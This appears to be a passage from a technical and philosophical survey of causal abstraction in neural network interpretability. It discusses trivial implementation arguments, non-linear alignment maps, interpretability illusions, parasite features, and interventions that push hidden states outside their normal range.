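Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before anyone looked for algorithms in neural networks. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that both go through the same steps. Putnam himself (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) argued that accounts this permissive are trivial, because they imply that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

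Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun from 10.0° to 10.1°, 10.2° and 10.3°, and a simple program turns a light on, off, on and off. If we translate 10.0° and 10.2° as "on" and 10.1° and 10.3° as "off", the rock goes through the same steps as the program. This works for any other program, as long as the rock's temperature never repeats during the run.

This translation covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done in other states. David Chalmers gave a reply in the 1990s that Geiger, Harding and Icard find compelling. He described a computation as having several components, like the cells of a computer's memory, instead of one overall state. A physical system carries out the computation only if each component corresponds to a part of the system and the parts affect one another as the components do. For the rock to meet this condition, heating one corner would have to change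 the rest of it the way changing one memory cell changes the rest of the program, and we have no reason to expect that.

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise by comparing the effects of interventions on the network with those of interventions on the algorithm. But trained networks spread information across many neurons, so the theory also allows an alignment map to define the network's parts. A map that is complicated enough can define parts that behave like the components of almost any algorithm for the network's task.

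### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this. Suppose a network and an algorithm both solve the same task. Then there is a reversible alignment map under which every interchange intervention on the network gives the algorithm's answer, as long as four further assumptions hold:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts, and of images whose pixels take a limited number of values.
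- Different inputs always lead to different hidden states, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible answer, each layer has at least one hidden state that makes the network give that answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

A small network shows how the proof works. It has two hidden neurons, *h*₁ = *x*₁ and *h*₂ = *x*₂, and outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.5. With inputs of 0 or 1, it computes "and". A roundabout algorithm for the same task is:

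1. Set *v* to 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Answer "true" if *x*₁ = 1 and *v* = 0, and "false" otherwise.

The network never works out whether its inputs differ, but we can still build a map that matches it to this algorithm.

1. We number the inputs, so that (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4. We then give each hidden state two new coordinates, both equal to the number of its input. The hidden state for (1, 0) becomes (3, 3).
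2. We pair *v* with the first coordinate. The number there identifies the input, so we can read off *v*, which is 0 for inputs 1 and 4 and 1 for inputs 2 and 3.
3. We make a swap. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), we copy the source's first coordinate into the base and get (1, 3). No input produces this mixed pair, so we are free to choose which hidden state it stands for.
4. We work out what the algorithm would answer. After the swap, *v* is 0 and *x*₁ is still 1, so the answer is "true". We therefore let (1, 3) stand for a hidden state that makes the network output "true", such as *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 5.
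5. We do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, using a different hidden state each time.

Every swap now gives the same output as the algorithm, so interchange-intervention accuracy is 1. This result depends very little on the network, because we worked out the algorithm's answers in advance and built them into the map.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. If we can list the inputs, we can also list the hidden states that they and all the swaps require. But even an endless list could not contain every possible hidden state, and whole regions of hidden states lead to each answer, so there are always unused ones to assign to the mixed pairs.

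The assumptions exclude some networks. For example, the hand-built network that compared two pairs of digits had the same hidden state for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). No map from that state can distinguish the two inputs, so an algorithm that was correct for all 16 inputs could still fail to match the network.

Large networks may rarely lose information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if activations have unlimited precision, a transformer with random weights gives different inputs different hidden states with probability 1. They acknowledge that the assumption about answers can also fail, because some language models have tokens that no hidden state would make the top choice. This seems rare in practice.

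The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, meaning that it fits particular examples so closely that it may be useless for others. They therefore also tested how well flexible maps work in practice.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

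Their first experiments used a task that compares two pairs of objects, where each object is a list of four random numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They tested three kinds of alignment map. The simplest assigned whole neurons to each variable, and the next was linear, like the rotations in distributed alignment search. The most flexible was a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or widening them. They trained the linear and non-linear maps on 1.28 million swaps and measured accuracy on 10,000 new ones.

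With linear maps and a trained network, the algorithm that compares both pairs again fit well in the first layer and much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, it fit nearly perfectly in every layer. The apparent location of the comparisons in the network therefore depended on the choice of map.

The experiments also included networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy on the first layer, where a network that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

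Even the flexible maps reached an accuracy of only about 50% for one algorithm, which stores the first object unchanged and does all the comparing afterwards. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the experiments to show that the maps in the theorem are strikingly difficult to find. The result for this algorithm fits their reading, but flexible maps did much better with the other algorithms for this task. Even where the search failed, the hidden states seem to contain the information, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same hidden state among 1.28 million. When they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fit those examples with an accuracy of over 99%, so it was probably not powerful enough to fit the full training set.

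The next experiments used language models and a task called indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and made their swaps in the middle layer.

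Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet with a non-linear map, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of all four sizes, and it was lower for the two smaller models after training. An untrained model produces only noise, so in these cases the map must have been performing the computation that the algorithm describes.

For the largest model, they also repeated the search at different stages of training. A map with eight layers fit almost perfectly throughout, even though the model only started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers fit perfectly only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The map had to be more complex when the model had learned less, which suggests that the complexity of the simplest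 successful map contains information about the network, even when the existence of a map does not.

### A correct match that does not seem to explain

It is tempting to blame these results entirely on overfitting, and to conclude that a simple map that works for all inputs would be trustworthy. A counterexample is the circuit from the previous section that compares two pairs of digits and works out whether the left pair matches, but never uses that result. Geiger, Harding and Icard call it M*, and it has two internal variables:

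- *d*₁ is 1 if the left pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
- *d*₂, which is also the circuit's answer, is 1 if both pairs show the same relation, and 0 otherwise.

In the usual algorithm, *b*₁ records whether the two items in the left pair match, *b*₂ does this for the right pair, and the answer is "same" if *b*₁ and *b*₂ are equal.

We can translate the circuit's variables into the algorithm's by letting *b*₁ equal *d*₁ and setting *b*₂ to 1 if *d*₁ = *d*₂ and to 0 otherwise. This translation fits on one line, is correct for every input, and is reversible. For example, if the left pair differs and the two pairs show the same relation, the right pair must differ too.

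The table shows what happens when we try to set *b*₁ to 0 for the input (0, 0, 1, 1). Both pairs match, so the ordinary answer is "same". According to the algorithm, the answer should change to "different".

| Change to the circuit | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | same |
| set *d*₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | same |
| set *d*₁ to 0 and rewire *d*₂ to check whether the right pair differs | 0 | 0 | different |

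Changing *d*₁ alone has no effect on the answer. Only the change in the last line of the table corresponds to setting *b*₁, and it replaces the step that produces the circuit's answer. These combined changes still behave like proper interventions on the algorithm's variables. We can set the two comparisons in either order, and setting one doesn't disturb the other.

The circuit therefore counts as implementing the algorithm, even though it doesn't rely on the two comparisons. If a fault made the circuit misjudge the left pair, *d*₁ would be wrong but the answer would still be right. In a system that relied on the comparisons, the same fault would lead to a wrong answer. The algorithm correctly describes the effects of the combined changes in the last line of the table, but it doesn't reliably predict what would happen if one of the circuit's parts broke.

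### Allowing only linear maps

The most common way to avoid trivial matches is to permit only linear maps, such as rotations. This excludes both of the artificial matches above. Consider two swaps in the "and" network under the roundabout algorithm:

- The base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0). The algorithm's answer becomes "true", so *h*₁ + *h*₂ has to rise from 1 to more than 1.5.
- The base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1). The algorithm's answer becomes "false", so *h*₁ + *h*₂ has to fall from 2 to 1.5 or less.

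In both swaps, the source differs from the base only in that *x*₁ is 0 instead of 1. Under a linear map, the effect of a swap on the hidden state depends only on the difference between source and base, so *h*₁ + *h*₂ must change by the same amount in both swaps. It cannot rise in one and fall in the other, so no linear map matches the network to this algorithm. A similar argument rules out the match between M* and the usual algorithm, if we treat *d*₁ and *d*₂ as ordinary numbers.

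The best experimental evidence for the restriction comes from networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues had chosen themselves. The task was to judge whether

(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)

is true, where *p*, *q* and *r* each state that two objects are equal. One algorithm follows this formula as written. Another first works out "*p* or *r*" and then combines the result with *q*, which always gives the same answer. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, and then tested both algorithms on both networks.

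With linear maps, the algorithm each network was trained to implement fit perfectly in the second layer, where the network was trained to store that algorithm's variables. The rival algorithm scored only about 0.75 there in one network and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fit both networks almost perfectly. The non-linear maps were tested on swaps that were not in their training data, so ordinary overfitting does not explain why the wrong algorithm also fit.

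We also have reasons to expect linear encodings in trained networks. Each neuron begins by computing a weighted sum, so later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that located variables with linear methods, in tasks such as arithmetic, recalling facts and judging sentiment.

But some networks encode information nonlinearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. In the hidden states, each symbol had its own direction, and the size of the activity along that direction encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. When a symbol appeared twice, both positions were encoded along the same direction. A linear map cannot separate them into different coordinates, so a researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss variables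 that the network uses.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix, and that non-linear probes recover grammatical structure better than linear ones. The circle is only a partial counterexample, since it lies in a plane that a linear map can find. The grammar result comes from probes, which do not show that a model uses the information they find. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly, but that may be partly because most researchers have looked only with linear maps.

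An encoding may also change during training. In the experiments with *p*, *q* and *r*, the fit between the first algorithm and the last two layers under linear maps improved early in ordinary training and then worsened, while non-linear maps kept fitting. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may have kept the algorithm but moved to a non-linear encoding. Their results show why this is difficult to test. A falling score with linear maps could mean that the algorithm has gone or that its encoding has changed, and a high score with non-linear maps is compatible with both.

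The restriction to linear maps therefore depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Interventionism does not supply this assumption, because nothing in Woodward's definition of a cause favours linear variables over others. Experiments that use only linear maps cannot establish it either, because they already rely on it. Researchers faced the same difficulty in an earlier debate about probes. A complex probe may compute a property itself instead of finding it in the network, while a simple probe may fail to detect a property that is there. Researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the debate.

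Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. If researchers have independent reason to believe that a network encodes certain features linearly, they can restrict themselves to linear maps. Otherwise they have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled rule for doing this. Even a linear map does not guarantee a genuine match, since an intervention based on it can change the output through a route the network does not normally use.

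### Natural properties and theories of content

Some philosophers would exclude strange matches by requiring that an algorithm's variables correspond to natural properties of the system. Mass and charge are natural properties, but the property of being either a teapot or heavier than the Moon is not. The map for the roundabout algorithm seems similarly unnatural, since it lets (1, 3) stand for a hidden state that we chose only because it gave the answer we wanted.

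Applying this idea to trained networks is harder, because we would first need to know which properties of a hidden state are natural. Single neurons are an obvious candidate, but networks often spread information across many of them. Directions in the hidden state space are another, but choosing them brings back the assumption of linear encoding. Naturalness also may not rule out the match with M*, since whether two digits match is an ordinary property.

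Others hold that a part of a network corresponds to the variable "the left pair matches" only if the part represents that the left pair matches. The philosophers Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla have each defended some role for representation in determining what a system computes. What a part represents might depend, for example, on how it arose during training.

This could greatly reduce the number of matches, but only if we can tell what a part represents without first knowing which algorithm the network runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves think that internal states often get their content from their causal role. If a permissive map can give a part almost any causal role, it can also give it almost any content, and appealing to representation then excludes almost no matches.

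Harding's conditions for representation do not avoid this problem. They require that the system use the information, and M* shows that whether it does can depend on which interventions we permit. Setting *d*₁ alone does not affect the answer, which suggests that the circuit does not use the information about the left pair, but the combined change does affect the answer, which suggests that it does. We therefore cannot use this condition to decide which change to count.

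Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that appeals to natural properties and to an independent theory of content both go beyond a purely interventionist account of explanation. The match with M* lets us control the circuit perfectly, and answer every what-if question correctly, in the algorithm's terms. Someone who rejects the match because it is unnatural, or because nothing in the circuit represents the right pair, has added a standard that we cannot justify by appeal to control and what-if questions.

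### Demanding predictions about new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to accept all these matches as implementations and to demand more of an explanation. They think a good explanation should usually also help us predict what the network will do with untested inputs. They even see something constructive in the theorem, because its proof amounts to a recipe for controlling a network in the terms of any suitable algorithm, although following the recipe may not be feasible.

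The recipe offers less control than it may seem to. To build the map for the "and" network, we had to work out the algorithm's answer to each swap and then find a hidden state that produced it. Anyone who can do this could make the network output "true" without mentioning *v*. The algorithm gives us useful control only if it applies to cases we did not use to build the map.

One experiment suggests that testing a map's predictions on new cases can distinguish a genuine match from an artificial one. Sutter and colleagues repeated their test on the largest Pythia model, but trained the map on one set of names and evaluated it on another. Even complex maps now failed for the untrained model, while for the trained model the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had perhaps learned which hidden states lead to particular names,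 which did not help with other names.

The test has to use inputs that differ in kind from those in training. The random models scored 100% on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, and in the experiments with *p*, *q* and *r* the wrong algorithm also fit new inputs. It is not obvious in advance which differences matter, and someone who had not thought to change the names would have missed the random models' failure.

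Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested more directly whether causal variables help with prediction. They tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct in tasks that involved manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They proposed two methods:

- Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model realises the key variables of its algorithm on a given input.
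- Value probing reads the values of those variables and uses them to predict whether the answer is correct.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by how reliably it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Both methods did well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, both did better than methods that used features of the hidden states without regard to their causal role. We would expect this if the algorithm explains the model's success. A model that answers correctly because it follows an algorithm should be more likely to go wrong when the algorithm's variables are not in place.

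This is good evidence that variables found by intervention can help predict behaviour on inputs other than those used to find them. It is weaker evidence about which maps to permit, since Huang and colleagues used only linear ones. To show that artificial matches predict badly, researchers would also have to find variables using very flexible maps and compare how well the two kinds predict the same new answers. The methods also predict only whether an answer will be correct, not what a wrong answer will be.

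The demand for prediction is the reply closest to interventionism. Giving a network a new input is an intervention, and asking what the network would then do is a what-if question. Demanding predictions about new inputs therefore widens the range of what-if questions to be answered but keeps the same standard. The same is true of predictions about further training. For example, if more training changed how M* judges the left pair but did not change *d*₂, the circuit's answers would stay the same, whereas someone who thought the circuit relied on separate comparisons would expect them to change.

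Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that prediction might also partly justify the preference for linear maps, if these are more likely to find the variables that the network itself uses. Linearity would then be a rule of thumb, which researchers could give up for networks where other maps predict better. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

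This reply has two drawbacks. First, it makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm very weak. With unrestricted maps, the claim implies little more than that the network solves the task and is large enough, and researchers who make it usually mean something stronger. Second, whether a match explains a network's behaviour will depend on which new cases we want to predict. A map that works for familiar names may be all we need if the network will only ever see those names, but such a map worked just as well for a model that had learned nothing.

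## When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

Even when researchers allow only linear alignment maps, a swap can produce the predicted answer through a route the network does not use on ordinary inputs.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment to show how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. They imagine a language model that continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They then add a neuron that is positive when the subject is feminine and negative when it is masculine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect the model's answers. Yet swapping activations along a suitable direction can make it look as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb is singular or plural.

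Suppose the hidden state is (*g*, *n*), where *g* is the new neuron's activation and *n* encodes grammatical number. The model writes "are" if *n* is positive and "is" otherwise. The base input, "The man next to the counter", gives (−3, −1). The source input, "The woman next to the counter", gives (3, −1). The model continues both with "is".

Now we swap along the diagonal, the direction in which *g* and *n* increase equally. Position along the diagonal depends on *g* + *n*, which is −4 for the base and 2 for the source. We add 3 to both of the base's coordinates to raise its sum to 2. The result is (0, 2), and the model writes "are".

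Whether the swap meets Woodward and Hitchcock's four conditions for an intervention depends on which variable we take it to intervene on. We can describe the hidden state equally well by the sum *g* + *n* and the difference *n* − *g*. The swap sets the sum to a chosen value, leaves the difference unchanged and affects the verb only through the sum. It therefore meets all four conditions as an intervention on the sum.

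As an intervention on gender, the swap breaks three of the conditions. The new value of *g* is 0, which still depends partly on the base's −3, so the swap has not cut *g* off from its usual causes (condition 1). It also affects the verb by a route that bypasses *g* (condition 2) and changes *n*, another cause of the verb (condition 4). A proper intervention on gender would set *g* to 3 and leave *n* at −1, and the verb would stay singular. The experiment does show that the sum affects the verb, but it is a mistake to call the sum "gender" just because it differs between the man and the woman.

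### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had earlier described a similar problem in a network with three hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = *x*,  *h*₂ = 0,  *h*₃ = *x*,  *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The network returns its input through *h*₃. The neuron *h*₁ also carries *x*, but it is disconnected, with no outgoing weight. The neuron *h*₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. The table shows the results with *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source.

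| Swap | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *h*₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| along the diagonal of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap has the same effect on the output as swapping *h*₃, although *h*₃ does not change. The disconnected neuron differs between the two inputs, and the dormant neuron carries that difference to the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The swap is a proper intervention on *h*₁ + *h*₂, but it bypasses *h*₃, the variable that normally carries *x* to the output.

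Large networks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 MLP neurons that feed into a hidden state of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space have no effect on anything later in the network.

Makelov and colleagues tested for the illusion in this model using indirect object identification, the task in which one name appears twice and the model must answer with the other. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to choose the other name. It had found no significant contribution from the ordinary neurons in layer 8, which lie between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the repeated name's position, once among these neurons and once in the whole hidden state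 after layer 8. They then measured how much swapping the value along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| Swap | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| all ordinary neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| direction among these neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
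| direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping along one direction among them removed almost half of that preference. Removing the disconnected part of this direction eliminated most of the effect, as we would expect if the direction worked like the diagonal in the small network. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect after the same removal.

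The same mechanism may explain an earlier finding that editing a layer can change a fact a model recalls, even when that layer does not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as discoveries about how networks distribute information. In the small network, 2*h*₂ is the same as (*h*₁ + *h*₂) + (*h*₂ − *h*₁), so we can write the output as

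*y* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) + (*h*₂ − *h*₁) + *h*₃

On ordinary inputs this is *x* − *x* + *x*. The disputed swap replaces the first *x*, and swapping *h*₃ replaces the last. Described this way, the network adds two copies of its input and subtracts one, and neither added copy is more real than the other.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network, where a change of coordinates can reverse the roles of the two directions. In a real model, that change would have to mix different components, such as a layer's neurons and the hidden state they write into. They expect a direction of this kind in every layer of neurons between two communicating components, and they find it implausible that all those layers contain two copies of a variable that cancel out.

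Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. The direction of *h*₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so *h*₃ would count as illusory. But this result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, brings the output back to 5, contrary to what Wu and colleagues expect. With that rescaling, however, the diagonal of *h*₁ and *h*₂ also passes, so the test cannot separate the two directions in this network.

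The two sides also interpret the experiment with names differently. GPT-2 small chooses the right name 91.6% of the time, so Wu and colleagues conclude that an intervention that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find any relevant structure. They point out that the model's preference for one name can fall by a large fraction when nothing of interest happens. If the two names have probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, changing them to 50.25% and 49.75% halves the preference. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference would matter even if it never changed the answer alone.

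The two papers agree on where the model mainly stores the name's position. In their own search, Wu and colleagues flipped about 70% of answers by intervening on the hidden state after layer 8, and 4% by intervening on that layer's neurons. (Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.) The papers still disagree about how often such directions occur in practice and whether finding one is a mistake. Whether it is a mistake seems to depend on the claim being made. The swap supports the claim that changing this direction affects the model's preference, but it gives little support to the claim that the model ordinarily passes on the name's position through these neurons, since swapping all of them had no such effect.

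### Parasite features

In the small network, half of the misleading direction has no effect on the output and the other half never varies. Sutter and colleagues show that a direction can mislead without meeting either condition. They say that an alignment map has found a parasite feature when it links two causally independent directions, one that separates inputs by some property and one that steers the output. Swaps then affect the output as if the network used that property to produce it. Each direction may have an ordinary use unrelated to the other's.

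Linear maps that are not rotations make this easier. A rotation must read and write a value along the same direction, which is why we needed the diagonal in the example with gender and number. A more general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. For instance, it could read only *g* and add 1 to *g* and 0.5 to *n* for each unit by which source and base differ in *g*. The man and the woman differ by 6 in *g*, so this swap adds (6, 3) to (−3, −1), giving (3, 2), and the model again writes "are".

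This swap gives *g* exactly the woman's value, so it meets condition 1 for gender. It still breaks conditions 2 and 4, because it also changes *n*. "The women next to the counter" might produce the same state, (3, 2), in which case the state would not look unusual.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists whenever the network has both directions and the inputs' positions along the first form two clusters that are tight enough and far enough apart. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

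To test this in trained models, they used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations: a rotation followed by a general linear map on two of the coordinates. They tested Pythia-1B on sentences with singular subjects, using an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Swaps on new sentences strongly shifted the model towards the verb that the algorithm predicted, more than with rotations alone. Yet anyone could refute the algorithm without looking inside the model, by checking which verb the model puts after "The woman next to the counter".

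Their second case is harder to dismiss because the algorithm is plausible and gives the right answers. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and an established benchmark includes the hypothesis that it uses a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so we carry a one and get 91. In 18 + 11, there is nothing to carry. If we copy the variable from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to reveal such a variable, but the more flexible map appeared to reveal one, with the best results in layer 20.

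Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same property change the answer by other amounts. The maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition adds 3 when there is a one to carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model carries the one in this way. They also tested points across the two coordinates that the map had found. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed along the other diagonal. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. Removing both coordinates from the hidden state lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates gave an average accuracy of 99.12%.

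Llama may still have a variable for carrying, and Sutter and colleagues note that it could store one non-linearly. Their definition also relies on the two directions being causally independent, a condition they leave partly informal. They suggest two signs of independence, either that the directions concern unrelated things in the training data or that moving along one does not affect where the output changes along the other. Knowledge of English is enough to judge whether gender and verb number are independent, but it can't tell us whether carrying and the size of the answer are, because those two ought to be related.

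### Activations outside the normal range

Some of these swaps put the network into a state that no input produces, such as (3, 2, 1) in the network with three neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is common. Suppose the ordinary hidden states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Almost every shape other than a box with its sides parallel to the axes has this problem.

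The paper then compared ordinary hidden states with those altered by three methods: adding the difference between the average states of two groups of inputs, replacing a hidden state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three moved hidden states outside their usual distribution.

Woodward's conditions restrict how we set a variable, but not which value we give it, so they allow values outside the normal range. Whether such a value matters therefore depends on what we want to claim, and the paper divides the cases on that basis. An unusual value is harmless to many claims if its departure from the normal range has no effect on the later layers. It can be harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, or if it changes the network's behaviour in untested situations.

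One of the paper's examples has a hidden state of four numbers, (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), which feeds into three neurons:

*k*₁ = ReLU(0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5)
*k*₂ = ReLU(*b* − 0.5)
*k*₃ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)

The network answers "A" if any of the three is positive and "B" otherwise. Two inputs belong to class A. The first gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and activates *k*₁, and the second gives (0, 1, 1, 0) and activates *k*₂. The two inputs in class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three. No input activates *k*₃.

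To turn a "B" into an "A", a researcher might add the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first state in class B then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network answers "A", but only *k*₃ is active, so the answer came from a neuron that plays no part in any ordinary "A". The researcher could wrongly conclude that they have found what normally makes the network answer "A".

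Adding a vector technically breaks condition 1, because the result still depends on the original state. That violation doesn't cause the problem, since overwriting the hidden state with the same four numbers would meet all four conditions and still activate *k*₃.

The example also shows that an unusual state can have effects that appear only later. If a further layer combines *k*₃ with a signal from elsewhere, the network may give a third answer, "C". In the paper's version, that signal normally has to exceed 1 to produce a "C", but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would not notice this change.

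As a remedy, the paper adds a penalty to the search for an alignment map. After each swap, it penalises the difference between the new hidden state and the average of ordinary states in which the algorithm's variables have the intended values. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to ordinary ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, a version that applied only to the variables' own coordinates cut the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting maps worked better on classes left out of the search. However, the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from ordinary states, and a state closer to normal may still activate a hidden pathway. The paper leaves open how to tell harmless departures from harmful ones.

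### Testing detectors on known cases

A detector of harmful departures is hard to test because we rarely know which interventions in a real network succeeded for the wrong reason. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and seven billion parameters. Each pathway activates only when its input exceeds a threshold, which is set just above the highest value the input reaches on any test prompt. The pathways therefore don't change the model's answers to those prompts, but an intervention can push the hidden state past the threshold. Liu and Chen ran every intervention with the pathways enabled and again with them disabled. An intervention that produced the intended answer only when they were enabled had succeeded for the wrong reason.

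In some versions, a pathway can be seen in single neurons because they leave their normal range. In the hardest version, it works through 128 existing neurons that each stay within their normal range, and only their combination is unusual.

The tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across models and tasks. A score is the probability that a detector ranks a success through the wrong mechanism above a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5.

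| Detector | Pathway visible in single neurons | Pathway visible only in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary hidden state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations towards ordinary combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from ordinary hidden states was often worse than guessing at identifying successes that used the wrong mechanism, because these tended to lie closer to ordinary states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

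The paper's own detector forces neurons later in the forward pass into the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This procedure more or less switches off the planted pathways, which makes the high scores in the middle column less impressive. In the last column, which is the real test, no detector did reliably better than chance on "he" and "she" in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's detector would presumably also miss a parasite feature that leads to a state like (3, 2), if plural feminine subjects ordinarily produce that state.

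Automatic searches often found the planted pathways. When the pathways were visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on "he" and "she" depended mainly on them. On "is" and "are", where the models' ordinary signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When a search succeeds mainly through a planted pathway, high interchange-intervention accuracy is not evidence of how the model ordinarily works.

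In GPT-2 small, nearly all successes on "he" and "she" depended on planted pathways. Penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the genuine directions, it still reported some successes, and at least 92% of these depended on planted pathways even with the penalty.

A search that ignores the model's output would not reward combining unrelated directions, though a subspace it finds could still combine them. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, use such a search to divide the hidden state into subspaces within which every input has close neighbours. They tested the division on components of GPT-2 small whose function was known from earlier research. The effects of swaps were more concentrated in a few subspaces than with a random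 division (0.71 compared with 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1).

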